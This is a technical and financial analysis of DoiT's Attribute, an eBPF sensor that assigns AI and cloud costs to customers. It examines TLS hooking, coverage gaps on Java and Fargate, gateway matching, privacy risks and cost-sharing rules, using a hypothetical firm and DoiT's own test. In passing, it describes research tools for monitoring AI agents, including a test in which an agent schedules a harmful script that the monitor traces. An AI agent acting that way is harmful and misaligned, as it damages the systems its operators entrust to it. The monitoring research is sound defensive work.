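Akamai cut its public cloud spending by moving programs from other companies' clouds to its own. Weil (2024), in *Gaining Control Over Sky-High Cloud Costs*, credits that project with a 40% reduction in one year and doesn't mention Attribute.

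According to DoiT, Island used its cost figures to make better decisions about prices and profit margins, but DoiT's summary of the results includes no savings figure. Claroty's chief operating officer said Attribute's data had influenced the company's pricing and contract negotiations. An engineer at Shasta Cloud mentioned "actionable savings" without giving an amount.

The largest savings on DoiT's customer pages are Finlex's. In the headline, DoiT writes that Finlex cut its cloud costs by 50%, while the figures below it are "over 65%" since 2024 and 40% from better visibility and a more efficient AI design. DoiT takes general credit for the savings in its summary and doesn't mention Attribute, which it bought about two years after they began.

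The accounts from Island and Claroty suggest that attribution may be more valuable for setting prices than for cutting costs. If Fernhill raised the retailer's price from $15,000 to $20,000 a month and the retailer accepted, Fernhill would gain $5,000 a month without reducing token use. Bain's *FinOps for AI* similarly argues that the aim is to put money into the AI projects that create the most value, not necessarily to spend less.

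None of these surveys or customer accounts compares AI spending before and after a company adopted attribution. The closest evidence is from McKinsey, which reports that organizations with mature forecasting save 10% more on AI than their peers. But forecasting isn't attribution, and companies that forecast well may also save by negotiating better prices or choosing cheaper models.

Comparing two monthly bills also wouldn't show whether attribution lowers spending, because model prices and the amount of work change quickly. A company with many teams could give a random half of them a daily report of their AI costs and compare the two groups' cost per completed task after three months. If it also gave some teams a spending limit, it could find out how much the report adds once a limit is in place.

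## What the sensor can and cannot see

A trial like this would work only if the daily reports covered nearly all of each team's AI use. DoiT's technical documentation lists programs that the sensor can't read without help, servers that the standard installation leaves out, and places where the customer has to change how its software starts. DoiT makes broader claims on its product page, where it advertises "100% AI allocated" and "0% code changes", and Solovey describes the kernel as "a layer that sees everything".

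### Reading encrypted requests

When Fernhill's gateway calls Claude, it encrypts the request with HTTPS before sending it. A sensor that monitored only network traffic could record that the gateway had sent 80 kilobytes to Bedrock, but not the model, the number of tokens or the customer.

To get these details, a sensor has to copy the text before the program encrypts it. Most programs leave encryption to a library such as OpenSSL, and an eBPF program can attach to the functions in that library that handle plain text. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, used this method to monitor AI agents. It works as follows:

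1. The program passes its request, in plain text, to a library function called SSL_write.
2. The kernel runs the eBPF program attached to that function, which copies the text and notes which process made the call.
3. The library encrypts the request and sends it.
4. When the reply arrives, the library decrypts it, and the eBPF program copies the plain text from a function called SSL_read.
5. Software outside the kernel puts the pieces together. A cost sensor would then look for the model's name and the token counts.

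The sensor doesn't need the encryption keys, but it has to attach to the right functions. Finding them is easy when programs share one copy of OpenSSL and harder when a program has its own encryption code. An eBPF product in beta from Wallarm, a security company, can read encrypted traffic on servers that use the shared OpenSSL library but not on those that use Envoy, a popular program for routing web traffic. Some LLM gateways are built on Envoy, so a company should test its own gateway before relying on any sensor.

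Programs written in Go also normally do their own encryption. A sensor can support them by attaching to Go's functions instead. Coralogix's *eBPF application auto-instrumentation with OBI* lists the OpenTelemetry sensor's HTTPS support separately for Java, Node.js and Go. DoiT calls Java "the one case" where its own sensor needs help. This implies that the sensor can read Go programs, but DoiT's Java guide doesn't explain how.

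Long messages are also a problem because eBPF programs have very little working memory. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar research tool that copies at most about 128 KiB at a time, or roughly 33,000 tokens of English. The tool recognizes a model request from its opening words, so an incomplete copy is often good enough for a security investigation. A cost sensor also needs the end of the message, since the final token count of a streamed reply usually comes in the last piece. DoiT doesn't publish the equivalent limit for Attribute.

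### The extra component for Java

Java is common in banks and other large companies, so the exception in DoiT's guide is an important one. Without help, the sensor receives only scrambled data from an encrypted Java connection. DoiT's solution is an add-on that runs inside the Java program, copies the text on the unencrypted side and passes it to the sensor. (DoiT calls it a Java agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.)

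Customers can install the add-on in two ways. The sensor can load it into Java programs that are already running, usually within half a second of a program's start. This requires no work on each program, but the add-on misses connections that were already open. If Fernhill's drafting program were written in Java and had kept the same connections to the gateway open for weeks, the traffic would stay unreadable until the program opened new connections or Fernhill restarted it.

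Alternatively, Kubernetes can insert the add-on whenever it creates a pod. That covers every connection from the start, but Fernhill would have to mark the programs it wanted to include and then recreate their pods. Neither method works with OpenJ9, one of the main alternatives to the standard Java engine. The guide covers only Kubernetes and refers customers with other systems to DoiT's support staff.

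If the add-on fails to load, the Java program keeps running. This is the right design for a live service, but DoiT warns that a missing add-on "produces no obvious symptom". The untracked spending should appear as unassigned when DoiT compares its records with the bill, but the comparison wouldn't show which program it came from. DoiT criticizes SDKs for a similar weakness.

The guide contradicts some of DoiT's marketing. Palmer wrote that an eBPF sensor works the same way whatever language a program is written in and, in an article on cost attribution, that installation requires no edits to Kubernetes configuration files. But marking programs for the add-on normally means editing those files. The claim of "no code changes" is accurate, because the customer's source code stays the same. However, "zero instrumentation", the phrase in Heinemann's press release, is wrong for encrypted Java programs,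 and DoiT uses the word "instrumentation" in the guide's title.

Fernhill might avoid the problem for its model calls. If its programs send requests to the gateway unencrypted inside its own network, the sensor can read them without the add-on, even if the programs are written in Java.

### Kubernetes, EC2, ECS and Fargate

The sensor's coverage also depends on where a program runs. EC2 is AWS's service for renting virtual servers. ECS runs containers on a group of those servers, and Fargate runs containers without the customer having to manage a server.

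| Where the program runs | How the customer installs the sensor | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Once for each cluster | Encrypted Java traffic without the add-on |
| EC2 | With a script on each server, or in the image for new servers | Linux kernels older than 5.10 |
| ECS on EC2 servers | A template for each region, then a service for each cluster | Older kernels, and ARM processors under the default settings |
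| Fargate | By changing each program's task definition | Programs whose definitions nobody changed |

Customers can easily overlook that DoiT's template for ECS works only on servers with traditional x86 processors, not on those with ARM processors, such as AWS's Graviton chips. DoiT also tells customers to turn off a safety feature that would remove the sensor from every server if it failed to start on some of them. A company with both kinds of processor can ask DoiT for a second definition if it knows it needs one.

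Fargate is a bigger exception. According to Datadog's *Setting up Workload Protection on AWS Fargate*, its security product can't use eBPF there because customers have no access to the host's kernel. The product instead uses ptrace, an older Linux feature that lets one program follow what another does.

DoiT's sensor for Fargate runs inside the customer's own container. DoiT's *Attribute Sensor for AWS Fargate* explains how to change the task definition, which tells AWS how to start a program. The customer adds settings, a shared folder and an extra container that delivers the sensor's files, then has the sensor's launcher start the program. *Attribute Sensor for AWS Fargate (Java Edition)* has customers make similar changes and load the Java add-on.

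DoiT doesn't explain how this sensor reads traffic. If Datadog is right about access to the kernel, the sensor can't be using the eBPF method on which DoiT bases its case. Coverage also depends on engineers remembering to change each definition, the weakness that measuring in the kernel was supposed to remove. In its general Fargate guide, DoiT promises to divide the costs of storage, databases and other resources, but it doesn't mention model calls. A company that runs its AI programs on Fargate should ask DoiT to demonstrate that it can track token costs there.

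The sensor also adds to the Fargate bill. DoiT recommends giving each task one more virtual processor, which would double the processor capacity of a task that had only one.

Because of these differences, the 15-minute installation is a best case, plausible for one Kubernetes cluster whose programs use ordinary encryption libraries. A company with four ECS clusters in each of three regions would have to install three templates and create twelve services. Even Solovey said that costs per customer typically appear in the first week rather than on the first day.

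The 90-day onboarding plan allows even more time. DoiT's engineers review the customer's kernels and security requirements before they install the sensor. At most companies, getting permission to install software that can read decrypted traffic will probably take longer than installing it.

### Laptops, hosted agents and subscriptions

Some of the AI requests a company pays for never pass through its servers. For example, Fernhill's engineers might use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on their laptops. Both research teams showed that an eBPF sensor can read Claude Code's traffic on Linux machines. But DoiT's installation guides are for servers and containers, and most office laptops run Windows or macOS.

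DoiT could still import the cost of those tools from Anthropic's billing data and perhaps divide it by access key. Fernhill could also send the engineers' requests through its gateway, where a sensor might identify each engineer by key. groundcover's *AI Observability*, which documents a competing sensor, describes separate integrations for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whose data doesn't appear with the model calls that the sensor records.

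A similar gap exists for agents that a provider hosts. If Fernhill moved its refund agent to Anthropic's managed service, the agent's model calls would run on Anthropic's computers. A sensor at Fernhill could record the request that started the agent and any calls the agent made back to Fernhill's systems, but not the steps in between.

AWS has a comparable service called Bedrock AgentCore. In September 2026, DoiT published an example that uses an eBPF sensor to divide a rendering agent's Bedrock and GPU costs by customer. The sensor can directly measure only what runs on machines where the customer can install it. AWS says AgentCore can also run agents on EC2 servers in the customer's account. AWS still manages those servers, so a customer would need to check whether AWS allows it to install a privileged sensor on them. According to APMdigest, groundcover instead shows data reported by AgentCore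 alongside data from the customer's own systems.

The sensor also cannot detect most subscription use. When an employee uses ChatGPT in a browser, the request goes from the laptop to OpenAI without passing through Fernhill's servers. To find out what the employee used the subscription for, Fernhill would need OpenAI's reports or software on the laptop. The sensor would add little for a company that spends most of its AI budget on subscriptions and coding tools.

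### Matching requests across a gateway

DoiT says the sensor reads traffic "into/out of the gateway" and works with both managed and self-hosted gateways. The two cases are quite different.

If Fernhill runs its own gateway, it can put sensors on that machine and on the machines that call it. The incoming request identifies the drafting program and perhaps the bank, and the outgoing request shows what Fernhill asked Bedrock to do. The sensor has to match the two requests. If another company runs the gateway, Fernhill can install sensors only on the calling side and can't see what the gateway sends to the provider.

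The simplest way to link events is by their timing. AgentSight connects a model's reply with what an agent does next by looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds. This would be less reliable at a busy gateway. At 40 requests a second, about 20 would arrive in any half-second, so the sensor would also have to compare their contents. That could be hard because Fernhill's drafting requests all begin with the same product manual, and a gateway may change a request's format before passing it on.

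OpenTelemetry's sensor can use a more reliable method, adding an identifier to the request and looking for it at the next program. OpenTelemetry's *Configure OBI metrics and traces attributes* explains that, for encrypted traffic, the sensor puts the identifier in the network packets and must be present at both ends. This doesn't work for encrypted HTTP/2, a common version of the web's protocol that sends many requests over one connection. Go programs are an exception because the sensor can add the identifier before encryption. Attribute's sensor is read-only, so it probably can't add identifiers.

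Even a perfect match between programs would leave three complications:

- **Retries.** Suppose the bank's ten-cent request times out and the gateway sends it again. Bedrock may charge for both attempts, but the drafting program receives only one reply. A sensor on the calling side would count ten cents. A sensor on the gateway would record both attempts, but it might have no token count for the one that timed out.
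- **Saved replies.** Some gateways store answers and return them when the same question comes up again. The calling program still gets a reply with token counts, although Fernhill pays the provider nothing for it.
- **Batches.** A gateway may collect requests and submit them together at a discount, with the results arriving hours later. Timing is then useless, and the sensor needs an identifier for each request in the batch.

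Saved replies could considerably distort how costs are divided between customers. Suppose the bank and the retailer each send 500 ten-cent requests, and the gateway answers 300 of the bank's from storage. Fernhill pays $20 for the bank and $50 for the retailer. A sensor that counted requests only on the calling side would count 500 for each customer and assign each $35, and the total would still match the $70 bill.

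Bao and colleagues' system, AgentLoupe, handles long delays by labeling whatever an agent touches. When a labeled program writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any program that later opens it. In one test, an agent scheduled a harmful script to run an hour later, and AgentLoupe traced the script back to the original model request. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would miss the connection because a different program started the script long after AgentSight's time limit.

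This could help with Fernhill's refund agent, which works through the day's requests at night. But the labels follow files and network connections within a machine, so they could get lost if the refund list were in a database that AWS manages. Bao and colleagues also tested only two cases and didn't measure how often the labels are wrong. DoiT publishes no error rate for matching requests either.

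A gateway's own log avoids most of these difficulties because it can record which requests the gateway retried or answered with a stored response. If Fernhill installs Attribute, it should compare the sensor's figures with that log for a few weeks.

### What the sensor reads and what it sends

To find token counts and customer numbers, the sensor has to read the traffic that contains them. At Fernhill, that traffic includes emails from bank customers and perhaps patients' messages to the clinics. Even if only totals leave Fernhill's network, as DoiT promises, the sensor handles the full text first. Fernhill may need to tell its customers about this and check that its contracts with them allow it.

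DoiT's ECS guide says where the sensor sends its data, over an encrypted connection, but does not list the fields it sends. DoiT's product page lists SOC 2, GDPR and ISO 27001. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 concern how a company manages security, and GDPR is Europe's data protection law, so Fernhill cannot tell from them whether the data includes a customer's name or part of a prompt. Fernhill could check this at its own collection point.

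Similar products vary in how they handle prompts. New Relic doesn't collect prompt text unless the customer turns this on, but its sensor has no built-in way to mask sensitive parts. groundcover collects full prompts and replies, and can store them in the customer's own cloud account. OpenTelemetry lets engineers choose which fields to record and write rules to hide others. DoiT could easily show how Attribute handles prompts by publishing a complete sample of what the product sends.

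The sensor's broad access to its host is a separate risk, though a common one. Wallarm's sensor also runs in privileged mode, while OpenTelemetry's can run with full administrator rights or with only the permissions the chosen features need. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that eBPF creates a privileged target for attackers, and that tampering with its memory can go unmonitored. An attacker who took over a sensor might read customers' emails or alter the cost records to hide stolen AI use.

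Updates deserve attention for the same reason. DoiT's installation script for EC2 always downloads the latest version, so Fernhill couldn't test one version and then use the script to install it on its other servers a month later. Fernhill could avoid this by building the tested version into a server image. On ECS, customers can choose a version.

### How much the sensor slows a server

Researchers have measured the delay that comparable sensors add, though not the delay from Attribute's. Two teams timed Claude Code on three kinds of programming work, with and without a sensor. Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight, running each task three times. Bao and colleagues tested both AgentSight and their own tool, averaging five runs.

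| Task | AgentSight, 2025 test | AgentSight, 2026 test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight added an average of 2.9% in the original test. AgentLoupe was slower mainly because it follows labels between programs and files. With that feature off, it added 3.1% at most and appeared to make compiling 0.1% faster. Since a sensor can't speed up a compiler, differences of about a percentage point may be due to chance.

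These results suggest that reading encrypted model calls adds fairly little delay, while tracing their effects through a system adds more. They are less informative about a busy web server, because a coding agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, which hides some of the sensor's work, and because Attribute also searches incoming traffic for customer numbers. DoiT's 5% cap applies to the sensor's processor use, so it isn't directly comparable with these delays.

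Memory could matter more on small servers, because the sensor's 500 MiB limit on EC2 is about a quarter of the memory on a 2 GiB machine. On ECS, the sensor reserves 512 MiB and can use up to 1,024 MiB. The Java add-on should have little effect on speed, since DoiT says it adds less than a millionth of a second to each read or write.

### Other sensors on the market

Attribute needs the providers' billing data to calculate final costs. Kinha told CRN that DoiT was "the only vendor" offering real-time attribution of shared cloud costs from the kernel without depending on anyone's reports, but the claim about not depending on reports isn't literally true.

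Competitors also had much of the technology first. In August 2025, eleven months before Attribute's launch under DoiT, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that groundcover's eBPF product could record calls to OpenAI and Anthropic, including token use. groundcover now also calculates each call's cost, and New Relic's sensor does similar work. Sentrilite sells a tool that uses kernel hooks to assign computing and network costs to individual programs, without tags or code changes.

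OpenTelemetry's free sensor has reached its first stable version. It records calls to OpenAI, Anthropic, Gemini and Bedrock, and to gateways that use OpenAI's format. It can also attach chosen headers to its records of ordinary web requests. If the bank's account number were in a header, Fernhill could link the clerk's click to the model call that followed and add up the tokens for each customer. Fernhill's engineers would have to configure this and calculate the costs themselves.

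DoiT may have a stronger case for being the only company that combines customer identification with the provider's bill. groundcover calculates costs from a list of model prices, which customers can replace with their own. Neither New Relic nor OpenTelemetry describes a complete cost report for each customer. DoiT calls its method "patent-pending", but a patent application doesn't show that competitors can't get the same result another way.

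Makers of similar sensors are more cautious than DoiT about what eBPF can find. OpenTelemetry says its sensor can't always recover application-specific details and recommends adding code to track business events. groundcover tells customers to add instrumentation to learn which agent triggered which call. DoiT promises that information without any instrumentation, so a buyer should test Attribute on a program that runs several agents in one process. Fernhill could also run OpenTelemetry's free sensor beside Attribute for a week to find out how much more DoiT's product can identify.

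## Whether shared costs are divided correctly

If Fernhill ran both sensors for a week and they agreed on every request, it would know how much each customer had used. It would still need a rule for dividing shared costs among those customers, and reasonable rules can give very different results.

### Costs that belong to several customers

The cached product manual is a small example. At Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.2, storing the manual's 18,000 tokens adds 18 cents to the bank's first request of the morning, and reading them adds about a third of a cent to the retailer's next request. Either customer alone would have caused the 18-cent charge, so Fernhill could just as reasonably charge them about nine cents each.

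Economists call this a joint cost, because a single expense serves several users. Fernhill's GPU cluster has larger joint costs. The cluster costs the same when it is idle, and nobody can measure which customer used an idle hour. The chips also process requests from different customers together, because that is faster than handling them one at a time. If a request takes one second by itself and two take 1.2 seconds together, combining them saves 0.8 seconds, but no measurement can show which customer deserves the saving.

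Reserved capacity leads to similar disputes. AWS's *Usage reporting for cost attribution in SageMaker HyperPod* gives the example of a team that used 200 GPU-hours, 170 from its own quota and 30 borrowed. The simplest rule is to charge the team for all 200. But if the 30 hours would otherwise have gone unused, the team could argue that borrowing them cost the company nothing extra.

Ordinary cloud reports also depend on such rules. To divide a server's cost among the programs on it, AWS has to price processors and memory separately, although customers rent them together. AWS gives a virtual processor nine times the weight of a gigabyte of memory, a ratio it derives from Fargate prices, according to its *Improve cost visibility of Amazon ECS and Amazon Web Services Batch*. On AWS's example server, a program with one processor and 16 GB would cost about 8 cents an hour. With a ratio of four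 to one, the same program would cost about 10 cents.

### Four ways to divide Fernhill's GPU bill

Suppose Fernhill's $6,000 a month pays for three GPUs at $2,000 each, which run 24 hours a day. During the same four hours each day, the bank needs two of them and the clinics need one. The retailer needs two for six hours each night. The customers therefore use 24 of the 72 GPU-hours available each day.

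Fernhill could divide the bill by busy time. The retailer accounts for 12 of the 24 busy hours, so its share would be half, or $3,000. Its total cost of $17,000 includes that $3,000.

Fernhill could also divide the bill by tokens. Suppose the retailer has 70% of the tokens because it sends long texts and needs only a one-word category in return. The bank has 20% and the clinics have 10%, but they also ask the model to explain each category in a sentence. According to carlboettiger.info, a model processes all the input first, then generates the output one token at a time. The bank's tokens therefore take more GPU time on average than the retailer's, so dividing the bill by tokens would overcharge the retailer.

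The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divides a bill by how much each customer adds to it. The amount depends on who is already there, so the method goes through every order in which the customers could arrive and takes the average:

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = (1 ÷ *n*!) × Σ [*c*(*P* plus *i*) − *c*(*P*)]

Here *n* is the number of customers, *P* is the group that arrived before customer *i*, and *c* is the cost of serving a group. The sum covers all *n*! possible orders of arrival, or six for three customers.

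If the bank arrives first, Fernhill must rent two GPUs for $4,000. The retailer can then use the same two at night, which adds no cost. The clinics require a third GPU because they are busy at the same time as the bank.

| Order of arrival | Bank adds | Retailer adds | Clinics add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, retailer, clinics | $4,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Bank, clinics, retailer | $4,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
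| Retailer, bank, clinics | $0 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Retailer, clinics, bank | $2,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Clinics, bank, retailer | $4,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Clinics, retailer, bank | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Average | $2,667 | $1,667 | $1,667 |

The next table compares this result with the other rules. The last column shows what Fernhill earns on the retailer, which pays $15,000 a month and uses $14,000 worth of Bedrock.

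| Rule | Bank | Retailer | Clinics | Profit on the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| Busy time | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | −$2,000 |
| Tokens | $1,200 | $4,200 | $600 | −$3,200 |
| Shapley value | $2,667 | $1,667 | $1,667 | −$667 |

The retailer's share of the cluster ranges from $1,667 to $4,200, although its use is the same in every row. All four rules show a loss on the retailer, but Fernhill would be worse off without it. Fernhill would lose $15,000 in revenue and save only the $14,000 it spends on Bedrock, because the bank and the clinics would still need all three GPUs. A second retailer of the same size would add $16,000 in costs, more than it would pay, because it would require a fourth GPU at night.

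The Shapley value suits a cluster whose size depends on its busiest hour, because it charges less to customers who use the cluster when others don't. But calculating it requires knowing what the cluster would have cost in situations that never happened, such as serving the bank alone, and no sensor can measure that. The calculation also becomes hard as the number of customers grows, because it averages over every order in which they could be added, and ten customers can be added in more than 3.6 million orders. Most companies would have to use a sample of the orders or choose a simpler rule.

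Fernhill could also leave the cost of the idle hours undivided. The customers would then pay $2,000 between them for busy time, and $4,000 would appear as unused capacity. This would be a poor basis for prices, because someone has to pay the $4,000, but it would show how much Fernhill could gain by finding work for the idle hours.

### Measuring the use of a shared GPU

To apply any rule except equal shares, Fernhill needs to know something about each customer's use of the chips. How much it can find out depends on how the programs share the chips.

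| How programs share a GPU | What Fernhill can measure |
|---|---|
| One program has the whole chip | All activity on the chip |
| Each program has a fixed slice of the chip (Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG) | Activity in each slice |
| Programs take turns or run side by side on the whole chip | Activity on the chip, with only estimates for each program |
| One program serves a model to all customers | Activity of that program, with no division by customer |

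The main activity counter on Nvidia's chips measures how much of the time the chip's processing units have work, according to the Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*. A program can keep a chip busy and still use it badly. The Kempner document cites Nvidia's guidance that a reading of at least 80% is "necessary, but not sufficient" for effective use.

Nvidia also supplies a tool that exports these readings and adds the name of the Kubernetes pod the GPU belongs to, or the number of the MIG slice, as ssup2's *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter Metrics* shows. In an example from AWS's *GPU Cost Attribution in Amazon EKS Using Amazon Managed Service for Prometheus*, three teams have three, two and two slices. Because each slice has one owner, AWS can calculate the cost of what each team requested, the cost of what it used, and the difference, which AWS calls waste.

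Fernhill's cluster is the hardest case in the table. A single program runs the text-sorting model for all three customers, so the counters can't separate the bank from the retailer. Fernhill has to divide the cost using information about each request, such as its token count or how long it took.

The time a request takes can also be a misleading measure of its share of the cost. Ingero's *Agent + MCP + eBPF* describes a model server on which one demanding request held up all the others for 9 to 11 seconds while the usual monitors showed nothing wrong. If Fernhill charged by elapsed time, the customers who had to wait would pay for the delay. Training jobs on a shared GPU also slow each other down and take inconsistent amounts of time, according to *Prediction based GPU Sharing for Distributed Training*. Charging by time would therefore make a job's bill depend partly on which other jobs were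 running.

An eBPF sensor can collect some information about GPU work. *Auto-Instrumentation for GPU Performance using eBPF* (Grcevski, 2025) proposed attaching eBPF programs to functions in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. The sensor can then record each time a program sends work to the GPU or requests GPU memory. However, the program usually continues without waiting for the GPU to finish, so the sensor can record that work was sent but not how long the GPU took to do it.

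That also requires data from the chip. *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure* (2025) describes a system that combines eBPF measurements with events inside the GPU to find the causes of sudden delays. The system diagnosed 81–88% of them correctly and used 1.21% of the processor. That accuracy is useful to engineers looking for a fault, but a bill with a similar error rate would lead to disputes.

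### What DoiT means by "every GPU cycle"

Solovey and Heinemann both said that Attribute traces "every GPU cycle" to whoever caused it. DoiT's service description says that eBPF telemetry captures GPU consumption for each process and container, but doesn't explain how.

Other descriptions suggest a simpler method. On its website, Attribute describes its use of eBPF as "runtime network traffic analysis" and says the sensor watches traffic to GPUs. For shared GPU clusters, Attribute again says the sensor reads network traffic. DoiT also says it divides the cost of shared resources, such as databases and message queues, with "weighted models informed by actual runtime usage". Such a model might count a database write as three reads and divide the database's cost accordingly. DoiT doesn't publish the weights it uses.

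Neither Attribute's list of what it covers on AWS nor DoiT's installation guides for ECS and Fargate mention GPUs, Nvidia's counters or CUDA. Attribute therefore probably divides the cost of a shared GPU in proportion to the traffic to each program that uses it, perhaps with weights. That would work well for Fernhill's text-sorting model, because only the requests show which customer is responsible, but poorly for a training job that loads its data once and then computes for hours. It would not trace GPU cycles in either case. DoiT could settle the question by publishing the formula and the measurements that go into it.

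Competing products are more limited. Since September 2025, AWS has split the cost of GPU servers among Kubernetes pods, according to AWS's *Split Cost Allocation Data for Amazon EKS supports NVIDIA & AMD GPU* (2025). Both AWS and CloudZero, another cost-tracking company, base the split on how much GPU each pod reserves. Reservations are easy to verify, but they can't be used to divide one pod's cost among several customers. On AWS's service for large computing jobs, the cost of GPUs that several jobs share appears as unused, according to AWS's *Understanding split cost allocation data*.

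### DoiT's test of August 15

DoiT has published one detailed example of Attribute's results, though it doesn't involve GPUs. *More tokens, less money* (Kang, 2026) compares six AI agents running in a DoiT test account on AWS on August 15, 2026. Each agent ran continuously as its own Fargate service and called Claude Haiku 4.5 through Bedrock. The whole account cost $9.98 that day, including $5.99 for Fargate, $2.24 for Haiku, $0.70 for Claude Opus 5 and $1.01 for AWS's private networking.

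The three agents that used the most tokens cost the least in total. Kang gives separate Fargate and model costs for the orchestrator, route and dining agents. The other splits in the table are estimates that assume the remaining agents had the same two Fargate charges.

| Agent | Tokens | Fargate | Model | Total | Total with ten times the model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 315,010 | $0.70 | $0.53 | $1.23 | $6.00 |
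| Sites | 265,490 | $0.70 (est.) | $0.46 (est.) | $1.16 | $5.30 |
| Dining | 169,640 | $0.70 | $0.38 | $1.07 | $4.50 |
| Orchestrator | 125,750 | $1.18 | $0.30 | $1.48 | $4.18 |
| Chain | 123,730 | $1.18 (est.) | $0.30 (est.) | $1.48 | $4.18 |
| Conditional | 115,270 | $1.18 (est.) | $0.28 (est.) | $1.46 | $3.98 |

The estimates seem sound, because the six model costs add up to $2.25, within a cent of the Haiku bill. (Dining's total is a cent less than the sum of its parts because of rounding.)

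Kang concludes that token counts are a poor guide to what an agent costs, and this is correct for these agents. Fargate accounted for 80% of the orchestrator's cost and 57% of the route agent's. A company that looked only at tokens would have thought the route agent was the most expensive, when it was cheaper than half of the others.

But the ranking depends heavily on how much processor capacity DoiT reserved for each agent. Fargate charges for the processor and memory that a customer reserves, whether or not the program uses them. At the prices in Cloudchipr's *AWS Fargate Pricing Explained (2025)*, one virtual processor with 2 GB of memory costs $1.18 a day, and half a processor with 2 GB costs $0.70. These prices match Kang's figures to the cent, so the orchestrator probably had twice as much processor capacity as route. If DoiT had given all six agents half a processor, the orchestrator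 would have cost $1.00, and ranking the agents by cost would have given essentially the same order as ranking them by tokens.

The ranking also depends on how little work the agents did. With slightly more than twice the model use, route would have cost more than the orchestrator. With ten times as much, the order by cost would match the order by tokens, if the agents could handle the extra work without larger containers. A busy product's costs would probably look more like those in the last column of the table than those in DoiT's test account.

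Kang also mentions a 30-day period in which Fargate made up 71% of the orchestrator's cost. If the Fargate charge stayed at $1.18 a day, the orchestrator's model use cost an average of 48 cents a day, so the test day, August 15, was lighter than usual for that agent at 30 cents. If the other agents' model use were higher in the same proportion, the ranking would still hold, but route's advantage over the orchestrator would shrink from 25 cents to about 11.

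Kang leaves a seventh agent, toolcall, out of the ranking. It cost $0.93, of which only $0.24 was for Fargate. The remaining $0.69 is almost exactly the account's charge for Opus 5, so toolcall probably used that model. Kang doesn't give toolcall's token count, but because Opus costs more per token than Haiku, toolcall may have used few tokens as well as costing the least, which would make it an exception to the reversal.

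### How Attribute divided the model bill

Attribute displays a percentage called "Resource Accountability" next to each cost. Kang reproduces these percentages but doesn't define the term. Each percentage matches the agent's share of the corresponding line on the AWS bill. The orchestrator's $1.18 is 20% of the $5.99 for Fargate, and route's $0.53 is 24% of the $2.24 for Haiku. The other four percentages also match. Attribute evidently divides each line of the bill into shares.

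However, it doesn't split the Haiku line in proportion to total tokens. Route's cost is $1.68 per million tokens, dining's is $2.24 and the orchestrator's is $2.39, although all three used the same model. Rounding is far too small to explain the difference.

The mix of input and output tokens could explain the different costs per token. Anthropic launched Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. At those prices, and without caching, output would make up about 17% of route's tokens and 35% of the orchestrator's. Both figures are plausible for agents that do different jobs. If Attribute weighted the tokens by price, it divided the model bill better than a plain token count would have. But Kang doesn't publish the mix, and a split by number of requests or network traffic could also produce different costs per token.

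The finding about total costs would hold even if Attribute had charged every token at the same average rate. The orchestrator would have cost $1.43 and route $1.33, and the three agents with the most tokens would still have been the cheapest.

Attribute's results also left out part of the bill. Its total for the seven agents was $8.81, about 12 cents less than the account's charges for Fargate and the two models. The $1.01 for networking, a tenth of the whole bill, doesn't appear in any of the three breakdowns Kang shows, although DoiT promises to divide network costs. Some of that charge may have been unrelated to the agents.

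### Whether AWS could have produced the same ranking

Cost Explorer, AWS's tool for analyzing bills, can show cost per agent in some cases. The agents Kang discusses were an easy case because each ran as a separate Fargate service. Kang writes that Cost Explorer "can't show cost per agent at all", but that describes the report Kang used, which grouped costs by service.

AWS (2018) introduced tags for Fargate partly so that customers could divide its cost. According to AWS's *Tagging Amazon ECS resources*, a company can now have AWS tag every new task with the name of its service and use that tag in cost reports. The tag may not be enough by itself. Oli's *AWS ECS Fargate Cost Allocation* describes a company that was spending about $29,000 a month on Fargate and still saw the whole amount in one untagged line, months after activating AWS's tags. Oli found that the company also had to turn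 on AWS's split cost data and wait about a day. Tag activation and split cost data are both settings in the billing account, and neither requires a sensor.

In 2024, DoiT published Ciara-Cloud's *Unraveling the ECS Tag Propagation Puzzle*, which shows how DoiT used one of these tags to track a client's container costs. Attribute's setup on AWS creates a detailed billing export and, where applicable, ECS cost allocation tags, according to DoiT's *Attribute AWS integration*. The Fargate figures in Kang's test could therefore have come from AWS's billing data rather than the sensor.

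AWS can divide the Haiku bill too, because it has reported Bedrock costs by role since April 2026. DoiT would have needed a separate role for each agent and a new cost report before August 15, and Kang doesn't say whether it had either. With both, DoiT could have added each agent's Fargate and Bedrock costs in a spreadsheet and got the same ranking. Attribute saved DoiT that work, but the test doesn't show that AWS's tools couldn't have produced the ranking.

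Kang's test had no customers, shared GPU or LLM gateway. A harder test would have run several agents inside one Fargate service, or had several customers share each agent. AWS's service tags can't separate costs in those cases, which DoiT sells Attribute to handle.

### What a test of accuracy would need

Kang acknowledges that the test covered one day in one account and compared daily costs without measuring the amount or quality of each agent's work. The account was DoiT's own, with a bill of less than $10.

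The test has a more basic limitation, because nobody knew the correct split beforehand. The results fit the AWS bill closely, but they would fit it just as well if Attribute had switched the model costs of two agents. The comparison with cloud bills in DoiT's onboarding plan can likewise reveal missing costs, but not costs that Attribute has assigned to the wrong customer.

To test accuracy, someone has to create a situation in which the answer is known. For model charges, this is fairly easy. Fernhill could give the bank, the retailer and the clinics separate Bedrock roles for a month, so that AWS billed their usage separately, and hide that information from Attribute. The requests would still pass through the shared gateway. Fernhill could then calculate how much of the money Attribute had assigned to the wrong customer:

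error = ½ × Σ |assigned cost − true cost| ÷ total cost

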